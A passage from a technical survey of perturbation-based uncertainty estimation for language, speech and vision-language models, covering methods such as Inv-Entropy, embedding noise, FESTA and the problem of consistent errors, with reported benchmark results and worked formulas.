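| Clarifications (Hou and colleagues) | aleatoric | epistemic |

Every row uses the same formula, and different rows could produce the same numbers for different reasons. Suppose five clarifications of the question "Is the president of this country over 60?", each naming a different country, gave "no" the same five probabilities as in the Jay-Z table. The mutual information would again be 0.59 bits, but it would not indicate a fault in the model, because the correct answer may well be no for three of the countries and yes for the other two. The correct answer to every Jay-Z rewording is yes, so the disagreement there must be the model's error.

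The interpretation therefore depends on whether the correct answer should change between the edited versions. By the same test, "aleatoric" is a doubtful name for the 0.37 bits of average entropy in the Jay-Z example, because the two rappers' dates of birth are on record and a model that had learned them should not be uncertain under any wording.

Hou and colleagues tested their interpretation on 200 questions from AmbigQA, in which human annotators have marked the ambiguous ones. With clarifications by GPT-4, the mutual information separated ambiguous from clear questions with an AUROC of 71.7%, compared with 54.9% for semantic entropy. With the annotators' own clarifications, it reached 89.8%, so much of the difficulty lies in finding the ambiguity. The average mutual information was 0.67 for ambiguous questions and 0.28 for clear ones, where it should be near zero. Some of the model's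 inconsistency is therefore probably counted as ambiguity.

To detect wrong answers, Hou and colleagues replaced the clarifications with rephrased questions and used the total entropy. This gave an AUROC of 72.3% on Natural Questions and 89.7% on grade-school maths problems, compared with 63.8% and 88.2% for semantic entropy. This use doesn't require deciding which part of the entropy is epistemic, since the total is the same either way.

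### Where the labels become unclear

Real edits don't always fit into one group. Walha and colleagues give the example "Who's won the most World Series in baseball?", which could refer to a team or a player. A program told to paraphrase it might write "Which team has won the most World Series?" once and "Which player" the next time. The answers would then differ because the question is ambiguous, but a method based on paraphrases would attribute the difference to the model. Clarifications can fail in the opposite direction. *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation* (2026) points out that a generated clarification may not fully resolve the question, and any remaining ambiguity then counts as the model's ignorance.

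When a model answers paraphrases of a question differently, some researchers attribute the disagreement to the question, even when it is clear. Taparia and colleagues call this input ambiguity and recommend asking the user to clarify. One of their examples asks which Lloyd Webber musical premiered in the US on 10 December 1993. The question already gives the composer, country and exact date, so it is hard to see what a user could add. Liu and colleagues classify both SPUQ and the clarification method under input uncertainty, which they call aleatoric, although Gao and colleagues designed SPUQ's edits to measure epistemic uncertainty.

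Nikas, Subramani and Mueller (2026), in *Improving Confidence Estimation in Language Models with Linear Representations of Ambiguity*, distinguish ambiguity from epistemic uncertainty. A question such as "Where is the bank?" is ambiguous for every model, because "bank" can mean a place that holds money or the side of a river, while epistemic uncertainty depends heavily on the particular model. One rough check is therefore to send the same edited questions to a second model. If its answers are stable and the first model's are not, ambiguity is unlikely to be the cause. If both models' answers vary, the cause is still unclear, because both models may lack the same knowledge.

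Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci (2025), in *Position*, doubt that "aleatoric" and "epistemic" have settled meanings, and they find seven schools of thought with conflicting definitions. Suppose a model has narrowed a yes-or-no question down to two possibilities, that the answer is certainly yes or that it is certainly no. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its highest if measured by how much the remaining possibilities disagree, but close to its lowest if measured by how many remain. In one school, the labels only mark which uncertainty a practitioner intends to reduce. The label can also change in a conversation, because the uncertainty from an ambiguous question is no longer irreducible once the system can ask what the user meant.

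Estimates of the two uncertainties also often fail to separate in practice. Kirchhof and colleagues cite tests on other kinds of models in which the two estimates had rank correlations between 0.8 and 0.999. This is consistent with the nearly equal AUROCs that Cox and colleagues got from the two parts of the variance. The labels "variation between wordings" and "variation between samples" are usually safer because they describe what was measured, and the cause can be argued for separately.

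### How Inv-Entropy works

*Inv-Entropy* uses several wordings of a question and several answers to each, but combines them into one score. Most methods measure how much the answers vary for a given question, whereas this one works backwards from each answer to the questions that could have led to it. The paper's rationale is that very different prompts can produce much the same answer, so the distribution of questions given an answer should be a more stable basis for a score.

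The method starts with $N$ questions, the original and its edited versions, and one answer to each. A similarity function $a$ compares every pair of questions and every pair of answers. Dividing each row of similarities by its sum turns them into probabilities:

$$P_x[i,j]=\frac{a(x_i,x_j)}{\sum_k a(x_i,x_k)},\qquad P_y[i,j]=\frac{a(y_i,y_j)}{\sum_k a(y_i,y_k)}.$$

These matrices describe a random walk in two steps. Starting from answer $y_j$, the walk moves to a similar answer $y_k$, then from the question that produced $y_k$ to a similar question $x_i$. The chance of ending at $x_i$ is the inverse conditional distribution,

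$$P(x_i\mid y_j)=\sum_k P_y[j,k]\,P_x[k,i],$$

and the uncertainty score is

$$H=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}P(x_i\mid y_i)\log P(x_i\mid y_i).$$

The score uses only the terms in which a walk ends at the question that produced its starting answer. If all the answers agree, the first step can lead anywhere, and the chance of returning is $1/N$. If an answer resembles none of the others, the first step stays where it is and the chance of returning is higher. With around ten wordings, a higher chance of returning normally raises $H$. (The terms need not add up to 1, so $H$ is not a conditional entropy in the textbook sense.)

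This example uses the Jay-Z question and an invented similarity of 0.8 between any two different wordings. Two answers have a similarity of 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. The chance of returning is 0.206 for each of the three "no" answers and 0.214 for each of the two "yes" answers. With natural logarithms, $H$ is 1.64, compared with 1.61 if all five answers agreed and 1.71 if all five were different. The range is narrow, but ranking depends only on the order of the scores.

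If the similarity function rated all the wordings as identical, every chance of returning would be 1/5 and $H$ would be 1.61 whatever the answers were. The score therefore depends on having wordings that the similarity function rates as different.

In the standard set-up, the model answers each of ten wordings of a question five times, giving 50 answers. A program randomly picks one answer per wording, calculates $H$, repeats this 30 times and averages the results. Averaging makes the score less dependent on a lucky or unlucky sample, but the final number does not show how much of the uncertainty came from the wording and how much from random decoding.

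### GAAP and the search for diverse edits

*Inv-Entropy* also introduces a way to produce more varied edits, called genetic algorithm-based adversarial perturbation (GAAP). It breeds edited questions over several generations:

1. Pick out the keywords in the original question. Create a first generation by deleting one keyword or replacing it with a synonym, a broader term or a narrower term from the dictionary database WordNet.
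2. Select parents at random, favouring questions that are closer in meaning to the original.
3. Cut pairs of parents at the same point and swap their endings.
4. Replace or delete a further word in each result.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until a set number of generations has passed or no question has a similarity to the original of at least 0.7.
6. Draw the final edits from early and late generations, so that some are close to the original and others are further away.

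One example asks which golfer won both the British and US Opens in 1982. GAAP replaces "golfer" with "linksman", which is harmless, but also with "medalist" and "driver". WordNet may list a driver as a kind of golfer, but most readers would think of motor racing. In other versions, "championships" becomes "triple_crown" or "high_status". These edits do not reliably preserve meaning. According to the paper, the similarity matrices give less weight to questions that are less similar to the others, which should reduce the problem but not eliminate it.

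GAAP gave a higher AUROC than ordinary paraphrases on all three question sets, for both GPT-3.5 and Llama-3.1-8B. This may be because, under the formula, the score can't vary much when the paraphrases are too similar.

### Inv-Entropy's reported accuracy

The main comparison tested Inv-Entropy against seven other confidence scores, using GPT-3.5 and ordinary paraphrases. The table shows AUROC. The last column is for a version of Inv-Entropy that uses only one answer per wording.

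| Questions | Semantic entropy | Best rival | Inv-Entropy | One answer per wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 57.9% | 73.4% | 78.8% | 74.3% |
| SciQ (science) | 67.9% | 72.6% | 74.0% | 72.0% |
| Natural Questions | 66.1% | 67.5% | 70.3% | 65.9% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 51.8% | 64.8% | 78.0% | 60.4% |
| GSM8K (maths) | 58.9% | 67.8% | 69.5% | 67.7% |

Inv-Entropy scores highest on every dataset, but its results have standard deviations of four to six points. Its lead over the best rival is clearly larger than that only on MMLU, where the lead depends on which model measures similarity. With two other similarity models, its AUROC on MMLU was 68.9% and 63.4%, and the second is below the best rival's score. The extra answers per wording also helped most on MMLU, and they added two to five points on the other datasets.

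The model's temperature also matters. The AUROCs below are for TriviaQA, with one of the other similarity models. LUQ is a repeated-sampling score that measures how much the answers support one another.

| Temperature | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 57.9% | 67.9% | 70.0% | 73.2% |
| LUQ | 63.7% | 71.2% | 74.8% | 81.7% |
| Inv-Entropy | 87.0% | 79.5% | 82.7% | 81.0% |

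At a temperature of 0.3, repeated samples of one wording are nearly identical, so scores based on them provide little information, while rewording still produces variation. At 1.4, LUQ, which scores repeated samples, performs as well as rewording. Rewording is therefore most useful when the model decodes with little randomness.

Another competing method, kernel language entropy, had an AUROC of 15.5% at the highest temperature and was far below 50% on all five question sets. An AUROC that far below 50% means the score would rank answers well if its order were reversed, which suggests a sign error in the comparison. Reversing it would raise the AUROC at that temperature to 84.5%, above Inv-Entropy's, but it would still score below Inv-Entropy in the main table.

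*Inv-Entropy* adds a measure called the temperature sensitivity of uncertainty, which is the share of questions for which a score rises each time the temperature does. It can be computed without knowing the correct answers. Across the four temperatures, the Inv-Entropy score rose at every step for 19% of TriviaQA questions, and semantic entropy did so for 4%. Four different values in random order would rise at every step 4.2% of the time, so even 19% is modest. Semantic entropy is at a disadvantage because it takes few distinct values and a tie counts as a failure. More importantly, raising the temperature adds sampling noise and leaves the model's knowledge unchanged. A score that isolated sensitivity to wording could therefore do badly on this measure and still be good at finding wrong answers.

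## Adding noise to speech, images and token embeddings

The smallest possible edit to a sentence is one character, which is enough to turn "of" into "off". Speech and images allow much finer edits because computers store them as long lists of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel. Language models also convert each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, before processing it. Researchers can change any of these numbers by as little as they like, usually by adding random noise. When the noise is very small, a simple formula predicts how much the output will vary.

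### The variance formula

Suppose the output is a single number $f(x)$, such as the log probability of a word, and the input is a list of numbers $x_1,\dots,x_n$. Add independent noise $\varepsilon_i$ to each input number, with an average of zero and a variance of $s^2$. The gradient $g$ is a list of slopes, where $g_i$ is the rate at which $f$ changes when only $x_i$ changes. Over a short enough distance any smooth function is nearly straight, so

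$$f(x+\varepsilon)\approx f(x)+\sum_i g_i\varepsilon_i.$$

The first term does not vary. Variances of independent terms add up, and multiplying the noise by $g_i$ multiplies its variance by $g_i^2$. This gives

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x+\varepsilon)]\approx\sum_i g_i^2s^2=s^2\lVert g\rVert^2,$$

which is the noise variance times the squared length of the gradient.

The function $f=3x_1+x_2^2$ has slopes of 3 and 4 at the point (1, 2), so the squared length is 25. For noise with $s=0.1$, the formula predicts a variance of 0.25. If the noise follows a normal distribution, the exact variance is $25s^2+2s^4$, or 0.2502, which is very close. At $s=5$, the formula gives 625, but the exact variance is 1,875, because such strong noise often moves $x_2$ to values where the slope is far from 4.

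The formula describes local sensitivity, which is only indirectly related to correctness. A constant error in the output doesn't change the gradient, and a slope raises the variance even where the output should depend on that input.

Translations and yes-or-no answers change in jumps. Suppose a system answers yes when a hidden margin is above zero, and the margin is 1 with a gradient of length 5. Noise with $s=0.05$ typically shifts the margin by 0.25, and the answer changes in about three runs out of 100,000. With $s=0.2$ the typical shift is 1, and the answer changes in 16% of runs. Tiny noise is therefore enough for a user who can read the probabilities, but a user who sees only text needs noise strong enough to change the answer in some runs.

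### Finding doubtful steps in a model's reasoning

Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, use the formula almost directly. They want to find the doubtful steps in a piece of reasoning that a model has already written. If $h_i$ is the embedding of token $i$, the score of token $x_t$ is

$$\mathrm{Pert}(x_t)=\mathrm{Var}_{\varepsilon}\big[\log P(x_t\mid h_1+\varepsilon_1,\dots,h_{t-1}+\varepsilon_{t-1})\big].$$

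The method makes 20 noisy copies of the question and response by adding noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to their embeddings. The model predicts each token only from the tokens before it, so once the text exists, it can compute all the predictions in parallel, and one pass over each copy gives a new log probability for every token. A token's score is the variance of its log probability across the copies, which is about $0.001^2$ times the squared length of that token's gradient. In one test, accuracy rose slightly between 10 and 20 copies and hardly at all between 20 and 40.

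One of the test questions lists football players' positions and a series of swaps. Alice, the right midfielder, trades places with Claire, the goalkeeper, but Llama-3.1-8B wrote that Claire was now the *left* midfielder, giving "left" a probability of 77.3%. It later began a harmless summary with "At", which had a probability of only 25.2% because "After" or "Now" would have worked just as well. A score based on token probability would rate "At" as less reliable than "left". When noise was added, however, the probability of "left" fell to 69.6%, while that of "At" fell only to 24.8%.

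Wen and colleagues also tested a worst-case version, which replaces the random noise with one calculated change. They moved every number in the embeddings by 0.0001 in whichever direction made the whole response less probable, then measured how far each token's log probability fell.

The main test used 300 faulty responses to maths problems and 300 to logic puzzles from each of three models. GPT-5.6 marked the first wrong sentence in each response, and a human inspector agreed with 93.9% of a sample of 180 of these marks. Each method then flagged the 10% of sentences it rated most doubtful. The table shows how often the first wrong sentence was among them.

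| Method | Maths: Llama | Maths: Qwen | Maths: Mistral | Logic: Llama | Logic: Qwen | Logic: Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest token probability | 19% | 21% | 16% | 21% | 27% | 15% |
| CCP (probability corrected for synonyms) | 20% | 31% | 21% | 27% | 30% | 20% |
| TokUR (noise in the model's weights) | 27% | 26% | 28% | 27% | 29% | 25% |
| Repeated sampling | 21% | 20% | 15% | 23% | 31% | 16% |
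| Random noise in embeddings | 40% | 33% | 31% | 33% | 38% | 28% |
| Worst-case noise in embeddings | 45% | 35% | 34% | 42% | 40% | 35% |

The margin of error is about six percentage points. Random noise has a clear lead for Llama on maths, but its two-point lead over CCP for Qwen could be due to chance. Repeated sampling does badly here partly because it also flags the sentences that follow from the first mistake. Even in the best case in the table, more than half of the first mistakes were not flagged.

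A model can also be unsure of a step it happened to get right. Wen and colleagues looked at correct sentences that often came out wrong when the model rewrote them ten times from the same point. In Llama's maths responses, the riskiest sentence flagged using random noise came out wrong 27% of the time on average, compared with 31% for worst-case noise and 22% for token probability.

Flagging suspect sentences can help a model correct its answers. In a further test, GPT-5.6 reviewed the flagged sentences in Llama's less certain responses to 100 precalculus problems, and Llama then revised its work. Final accuracy was 51% when the sentences were flagged using worst-case noise and 43% when they were flagged using token probability. A majority vote among ten responses, with no review, also gave 43%.

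The extra computation is small because the model doesn't generate a new response. Twenty noisy passes took 0.90 seconds and the worst-case version took 0.28 seconds, compared with 12.79 seconds to generate the original response. But both versions need access to the embeddings and the probabilities, and the worst-case version also needs gradients, none of which are available to users of closed models.

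The method was much worse at finding false statements in biographies, where repeated sampling did best. Wen and colleagues suggest that invented facts have little basis in the preceding text, so disturbing that text hardly affects them. Confident mistakes are also hard to detect. If only two tokens are possible, the log probability of a token with probability $p$ changes $1-p$ times as fast as the margin between them. For the same variation in the margin, a token at 99.9% gets a score 90,000 times smaller than one at 70%. A correct token can also get a high score because it properly depends on earlier steps. The scores are useful for ranking sentences within a response, but they do not give the probability that a sentence is wrong.

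### Altered recordings in speech translation

In speech translation a user often sees only the translated text, so an edit has to be strong enough to change words. Andreeva (2024), in *Unsupervised Perturbation-based Quality Estimation for Speech-to-Text Translation Systems*, a bachelor's thesis at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, adapts Dinh and Niehues's idea to this case. Editing one spoken word at a time would require another model to find where each word begins and ends. Andreeva therefore edits the whole recording in four ways:

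- adding random noise
- resampling, which stores the sound with a different number of readings per second
- changing the speed, which also changes the pitch
- filtering out some frequencies.

The system translates each edited recording, and a text metric compares the new translations $t_1,\dots,t_n$ with the original translation $t$. If $\Delta$ is their similarity from 0 to 100 and $w_i$ is a weight chosen by hand for each edit, the score is the weighted average

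$$Q=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,\Delta(t_i,t)}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Another version compares $t$ with all the new translations at once and needs no weights. The chrF metric worked best; it counts shared sequences of characters, so different forms of the same word still match in part.

The test used English recordings from IWSLT23, a collection of TED talks and conference presentations with reference translations. Meta's Seamless M4T v2 translated the first 90 into German. Andreeva then measured each score's Pearson correlation with COMET, a trained metric that compares a translation with a reference. A correlation of 1 means a perfect straight-line relationship, and 0 means no straight-line relationship.

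| Source of the score | Settings | Correlation with COMET |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling | five rates from 21 to 25 kHz | 0.599 |
| Weak noise | standard deviations from 0.003 to 0.012 | 0.491 |
| Strong noise | standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.7 | -0.056 |
| Speed, five changes | factors from 0.66 to 2.1 | 0.412 |
| Speed, two extreme changes | factors of 0.66 and 2.0 | 0.063 |
| One filter | keeps 100 to 3,000 Hz | 0.378 |
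| Strong noise, two speeds and one filter | as above | 0.519 |
| Probability of the translation | no edits | 0.121 |

The best correlation is nearly five times that of the system's own probability, mainly because the latter, 0.121, is so close to zero. With 90 recordings, the 95% confidence interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.72 for the best score and -0.09 to 0.32 for the probability, so the best score probably does correlate better, though how much better is uncertain. Its correlation may also be too high, because the settings came from trial and error on the same dataset and the thesis describes no separate test set. It is also unclear whether the probability was corrected for sentence length, which could have raised its correlation.

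Weak noise did much better than strong noise, although the two versions also used different text metrics. Strong noise may do worse because it can produce a translation that has almost nothing to do with the recording, so its similarity to the original translation is mostly accidental. For example, one Portuguese recording means "We are big fans of our football club." At a noise level of 0.3, the translation was still "We are big fans of our team," but at 0.4 it became "We're in the middle of our first day of the festival."

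Resampling was the most successful edit, but the software probably played the resampled recordings at the wrong speed, which would make the edit a change of speed. Halving the Portuguese recording's sampling rate to 24 kHz gave "We're the biggest fans of our club", exactly the translation that doubling the speed gave. In both series, the translations turned to nonsense just beyond a factor of two. A drop to 22 kHz should do little harm by itself, since Andreeva notes that speech remains intelligible even at 4 kHz.

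Each edit took about 0.8 to 1.1 seconds on average, including the new translation, and complete scores took 4 to 8 seconds. The kind of edit made little difference to the time. Andreeva considers this acceptable for checking translations afterwards but too slow for live use.

The thesis also includes a translator designed to output the same German sentence for every input. It always got the maximum score because no edit could change its output. The correlation between these scores and COMET was zero.

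### Blurred images and reworded questions

For images, the corresponding method is test-time augmentation, which runs a model on several altered copies of a picture, such as brighter, cropped or mirrored ones. Averaging the predictions can improve accuracy, and the entropy of the average measures uncertainty, as it did for the Jay-Z rewordings. Which edits are suitable depends on the task. A mirrored photo of a cat still shows a cat, but mirroring changes whether the cat is to the left of the car.

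*VL-Uncertainty* (Zhang, Zhang and Zheng, 2024) extends this idea to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. The method blurs the image and rewords the question five times, pairing stronger blur with freer rewording. The score is the semantic entropy of the model's five answers. If it is above 1, the method labels the original answer a hallucination. With natural logarithms, this happens only when no three of the five answers share a meaning.

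This rule classified answers more accurately than ordinary semantic entropy in all 40 combinations of ten models and four question sets. For LLaVA-1.5-7B on MM-Vet, a set of 218 questions with free-form answers, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.1%. Blurring alone gave 77.1% and rewording alone gave 74.3%.

The size of this gain may be overstated. Every experiment used a threshold of 1, and edits tend to spread answers out, so more of them cross it. When a model is usually wrong, flagging more answers raises accuracy even if the ranking is no better. The chosen settings also scored well above similar ones. Blur radii from 0.6 to 1.4 gave 82.1%, but radii from 0.6 to 1.0 gave 74.3% and radii from 0.5 to 2.5 gave 76.2%. Changing the rewording model from three billion parameters to seven billion lowered accuracy to 73.4%. A real effect of blur would probably vary more gradually, so some of the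 peak may come from picking the best of many settings on 218 questions.

A larger comparison, *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas et al., 2026), found no overall advantage for VL-Uncertainty over semantic entropy. It tested 12 vision-language models and measured AUROC, which does not depend on a threshold. With ten answers per question, both methods averaged 71%. VL-Uncertainty was one point ahead on long answers, one point behind on short ones and three points behind on single sentences.

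*Visual Semantic Entropy* (2026), by contrast, reports that adding image edits to semantic entropy and a related score improved both for every model tested on one question set, by up to 9.5%. The benefit may depend on the images, since several of the paper's test sets contain pictures that are ambiguous or conflict with patterns a model learned in training. For general use, Seifi and colleagues provide the broader evidence, which suggests that blurring and rewording add little to repeated sampling.

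### Edits that should change the answer

A vision-language model that ignores the picture will give the same answer however much anyone blurs it. Bhattacharya, Kulkarni and Ganapathy (2025), in *FESTA*, address this by adding meaning-changing edits. If the question is whether a cat is in front of a car, one edited version asks whether it is behind the car, and the answer should change. Let $a$ be the share of answers that stay the same under meaning-preserving edits, and $c$ the share that change under meaning-changing ones. The uncertainty score is

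$$U=-\log a-\log c.$$

A model with $a=0.9$ and $c=0.9$ scores 0.21. One that nearly always repeats itself, with $a=1$ and $c=0.1$, scores 2.30, although it would look perfectly reliable judged by $a$ alone.

The table shows average AUROC for multiple-choice questions. The image questions (BLINK and VSR) are about the positions of objects. The audio questions are about the order, duration and number of sounds.

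| Method | BLINK | VSR | Order | Duration | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | 68% | 58% | 63% | 57% | 48% |
| Image or audio edits | 62% | 56% | 68% | 57% | 49% |
| Paraphrased questions | 68% | 59% | 62% | 58% | 43% |
| Edits and paraphrases together | 69% | 62% | 71% | 59% | 41% |
| FESTA | 86% | 88% | 89% | 77% | 77% |

Test-time augmentation with image edits alone does slightly worse than repeated sampling, and adding paraphrases helps only a little. FESTA does much better on all five tasks. On the counting task, where the models were right only 30% of the time, meaning-changing edits contributed most to FESTA's score.

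The test sets are small, with 100 to 143 questions each. One model answered 95% of the VSR questions correctly, so its AUROC of 92% depends on about five mistakes. The edits also have to suit the task. Trimming a sound does not affect a question about order but can change the answer to one about duration, and choosing suitable edits took some human supervision. Bhattacharya and colleagues used up to 120 edited inputs per question, although 16 for images and 20 for audio gave robust results. The method would miss a model that always confuses left with right, because its wrong answer would change whenever the question was reversed, as a correct answer would.

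*UHP Detection* (Ezzati, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) uses negation for a similar purpose. It turns a yes-or-no question into a statement and its opposite, such as "There is a cat in the image" and "There is no cat in the image". The model judges both statements on altered images and in paraphrased forms. For each statement and kind of edit, the method records anchored and pairwise agreement. A small classifier trained on labelled examples combines 14 such features into a prediction.

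The opposite statement helps catch errors that paraphrases alone can miss. InstructBLIP-7B's wrong answers often came with strong agreement on paraphrases of the positive statement, which would normally suggest that the answer was right. But the model's judgements of the negative statement conflicted with its original answer. If it had said there was a cat, it also accepted that there was none.

On AMBER, a set of questions about what images contain, the classifier's AUROC was between 78% and 84% for three models, compared with 55% to 64% for VL-Uncertainty. The full method takes 30 model calls, but a version with 10 reached 82% for Qwen2.5-VL. Some of the lead probably comes from the labels, since the classifier learns from 14 features while each competing method supplies only one score. On PhD, a harder set of questions, the classifier's AUROC for Qwen2.5-VL was 68% when it was trained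 on AMBER, compared with 79% when it was trained on PhD.

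## What output variation measures and what it misses

Perturbation compares a model's outputs only with one another, never with the facts. It therefore measures stability under the chosen edits, and stability is evidence of correctness only as far as wrong outputs are less stable than right ones. Four cases are possible:

| | Right output | Wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Stable under edits | high score, deserved | high score, misleading (a consistent error) |
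| Unstable under edits | low score, a false alarm | low score, deserved |

In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave two versions of Llama 3 8B an exam question about a woman who is 28 weeks pregnant and may have Lyme disease. Both made the same mistake. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, the base version chose different drugs, while the chat version kept choosing tetracycline, which has known risks in pregnancy. A perturbation score would flag the mistake in the base version but miss it in the chat version.

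How well the score works depends on two rates. Let $s_c$ be the share of right answers that are stable and $s_w$ the share of wrong answers that are stable. If the score only separates stable answers from unstable ones, a right answer outranks a wrong one with probability $s_c(1-s_w)$. Counting ties as half gives

$$\mathrm{AUROC}=\frac12+\frac{s_c-s_w}{2}.$$

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and 90% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones are stable. The AUROC for predicting correctness from stability is then 80%, and 92% of the stable answers are right. If wrong answers were as stable as right ones, the AUROC would be 50%.

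*Hallucination-R1* (2026) studies false alarms, where a model answers the original question correctly but a paraphrase of it wrongly. The resulting low score can lead a user to reject a correct answer. Ganesh and colleagues defend the low score. They argue that a correct answer that depends on how the prompt is arranged deserves as much caution as a wrong one, because another prompt could produce an error. That is a good reason to distrust the system, but the original answer is still correct.

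### How an error becomes consistent

A language model learns by raising the probability of the text it trains on, whether or not that text is true. A popular myth appears in the text in many wordings, so the model learns to repeat it in response to many wordings of a question, just as it would a fact. Paraphrasing the question then produces the same false answer.

In *Delusions of Large Language Models*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested part of this explanation by training models on synthetic data. Models made more high-confidence errors when a larger share of the statements in the data were false, and also when the false statements agreed with one another.

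The benchmarks that Ganesh and colleagues used fit the same pattern. Errors on TruthfulQA, which tests for misconceptions, mostly stayed the same across prompts. Errors on Med-HALT, a medical test, mostly varied, although many models had similar accuracy on both benchmarks.

They also checked what four existing detection scores respond to. These scores use probabilities, embeddings or repeated samples, without editing the prompt. For each of 16 models, they compared the average score of right and wrong answers, then of stable and unstable answers. On TruthfulQA, all four scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers, but none did between right and wrong ones. Across three benchmarks, the difference was significant in 11 of 12 tests for stability and 6 of 12 for correctness. These counts don't measure the size of the differences, so they don't show how much worse the scores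 are at detecting errors than instability.

Other confident errors are guesses. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that training and evaluation reward guessing over admitting uncertainty, which explains why a model states a guess as if it were a fact. A guess may well change when the question is slightly edited, so perturbation is more likely to expose a guess than a well-learned myth.

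### How common consistent errors are

Xu and colleagues asked models the same question several times and measured how much the answers agreed. They counted an error as a "delusion" if its agreement was above the average for the model's correct answers. The table shows all errors and delusions as percentages of all questions.

| Model | TriviaQA: all errors | TriviaQA: high agreement | Natural Questions: all errors | Natural Questions: high agreement |
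|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.8 | 5.8 | 45.3 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 17.4 | 9.2 | 39.1 | 22.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 39.8 | 12.8 | 61.8 | 19.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.7 | 10.4 | 49.2 | 10.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 46.1 | 7.9 | 68.1 | 11.1 |

On TriviaQA, the larger Llama model made far fewer errors than the smaller one but more high-agreement errors. These made up over half of the larger model's errors, compared with a fifth of the smaller model's. The larger Qwen model made fewer errors overall and fewer high-agreement errors than the smaller one. These comparisons are rough because each model has a different threshold for high agreement.

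*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines self-consistent errors more strictly, as those where 15 random samples all mean the same as the model's most probable answer. Among the nine Qwen and Llama models tested, which have between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, the larger ones made far fewer inconsistent errors on science questions, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

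If this pattern also holds for edits, perturbation becomes less useful as models improve. The invented model above is wrong on 20% of questions, and six of those 20 percentage points are stable errors. If an improved version is wrong on only 10% but has the same six points of stable errors, the share of wrong answers that are stable doubles from 30% to 60%, and the AUROC falls from 80% to 65%. The share of stable answers that are right barely changes, from 92% to 93%. The models in both studies date from 2023 and 2024, so the proportions may differ for the leading models of late 2026.

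Tan and colleagues found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of 36% to 54% for self-consistent errors, compared with 82% to 92% for inconsistent ones. Much of this gap follows from the definition, because an error that never varies has an entropy of zero, and no correct answer can have a lower entropy. The results for token probability are more informative, because its failure doesn't follow from the definition. Its AUROC was 46% to 63% for self-consistent errors and 65% to 86% for inconsistent ones.

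### Errors that edits can catch

All these counts come from repeating an unchanged question. Perturbation may still have an advantage, because an edit could expose an error that resampling would repeat. Qwen3-8B answered harp_1008 incorrectly in its original wording but correctly in all seven edited versions, which shows how this could happen.

In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B factual questions and varied the wording, instructions and decoding settings without adding hints. Of the answers that were wrong at first, 62% became right under at least one variation and 36% stayed wrong under every variation. In the remaining 2%, the model was never right but expressed uncertainty at least once.

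The 62% overstates what a typical perturbation score would catch. Some of the corrections may have come from the decoding settings, which resampling also varies. More importantly, a question counted as correctable if just one of many attempts succeeded. For the median correctable question, only 17% of the paraphrases led Gemma to the right answer, and 13% led Llama to it. If the chances are independent, five paraphrases of such a question would produce at least one right answer 61% of the time for Gemma and 50% for Llama. Even then, one right answer and four repetitions of the original error give an anchored agreement of 0.8, which would pass many thresholds.

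However, the 36% overstates the number of consistent errors. A model can answer a question wrongly under every variation but give a different wrong answer each time, which would correctly lower the score. Testing more variations could also produce a right answer to some of these questions.

When Kim and colleagues added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know", the share of wrong answers that were never right and never uncertain fell from 36% to 4%. However, such an instruction may also lead a model to withhold right answers. *Not One Belief* (2026) tested a similar invitation to abstain on Qwen2.5-7B. After two rounds of questioning, the model abstained on 94% of the questions it had twice answered wrongly and on 62% of those it had twice answered correctly.

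Asking again without such an offer hardly helped. Of 81 answers that were wrong in both rounds, continued questioning had corrected one by the third round and three by the tenth. Asking only the original question in a fresh chat corrected none.

A model can also make consistent errors on questions it is able to answer correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) selected questions that a model reliably answered correctly when asked directly, then looked for other prompts that led it to answer wrongly. The model was highly certain in 9% to 43% of these errors, depending on the setting, and the high-certainty errors were more consistent across prompts than the others. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes similar errors with high token probability and low semantic entropy. Small edits to a misleading prompt could therefore miss an error that asking the question directly would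 reveal.

### Looking beyond the outputs

A second model can help detect consistent errors because different models tend to make different ones. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors.

They used this to build a detector. A second model reads the question and the first model's answer. A small classifier, trained on labelled examples, then uses the second model's internal values to predict whether the answer is right. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, the AUROC was 82.5% using Qwen's own internal values and 87.4% using only those of Llama-3.1-70B. A detector that uses only the second model's values could also check answers from a closed model, since only the checking model has to be open. Part of the improvement may be because the larger model can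 answer more of the questions correctly.

*From Flat Facts to Sharp Hallucinations* (Liew, Tan and Abdul Majeed, 2026) defines a "stubborn hallucination" as a wrong answer whose probabilities hardly change when small random noise is added to the input embeddings. Right answers can be just as stable, so output variation cannot separate the two. Its method therefore still perturbs the input but measures something other than the output.

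Their proposal concerns the model's weights. A fact learned from many contexts, they suggest, has broad support, so small changes to the weights do little harm. A memorised error depends on a precise combination of weights. To test for this, the method calculates the gradient $g$, which shows how changing the weights in the last block of the network would affect the probability of the answer. It then adds noise to the input, calculates a new gradient $g'$, and combines the two:

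$$S=\lVert g\rVert\,\bigl(1-\cos(g,g')\bigr).$$

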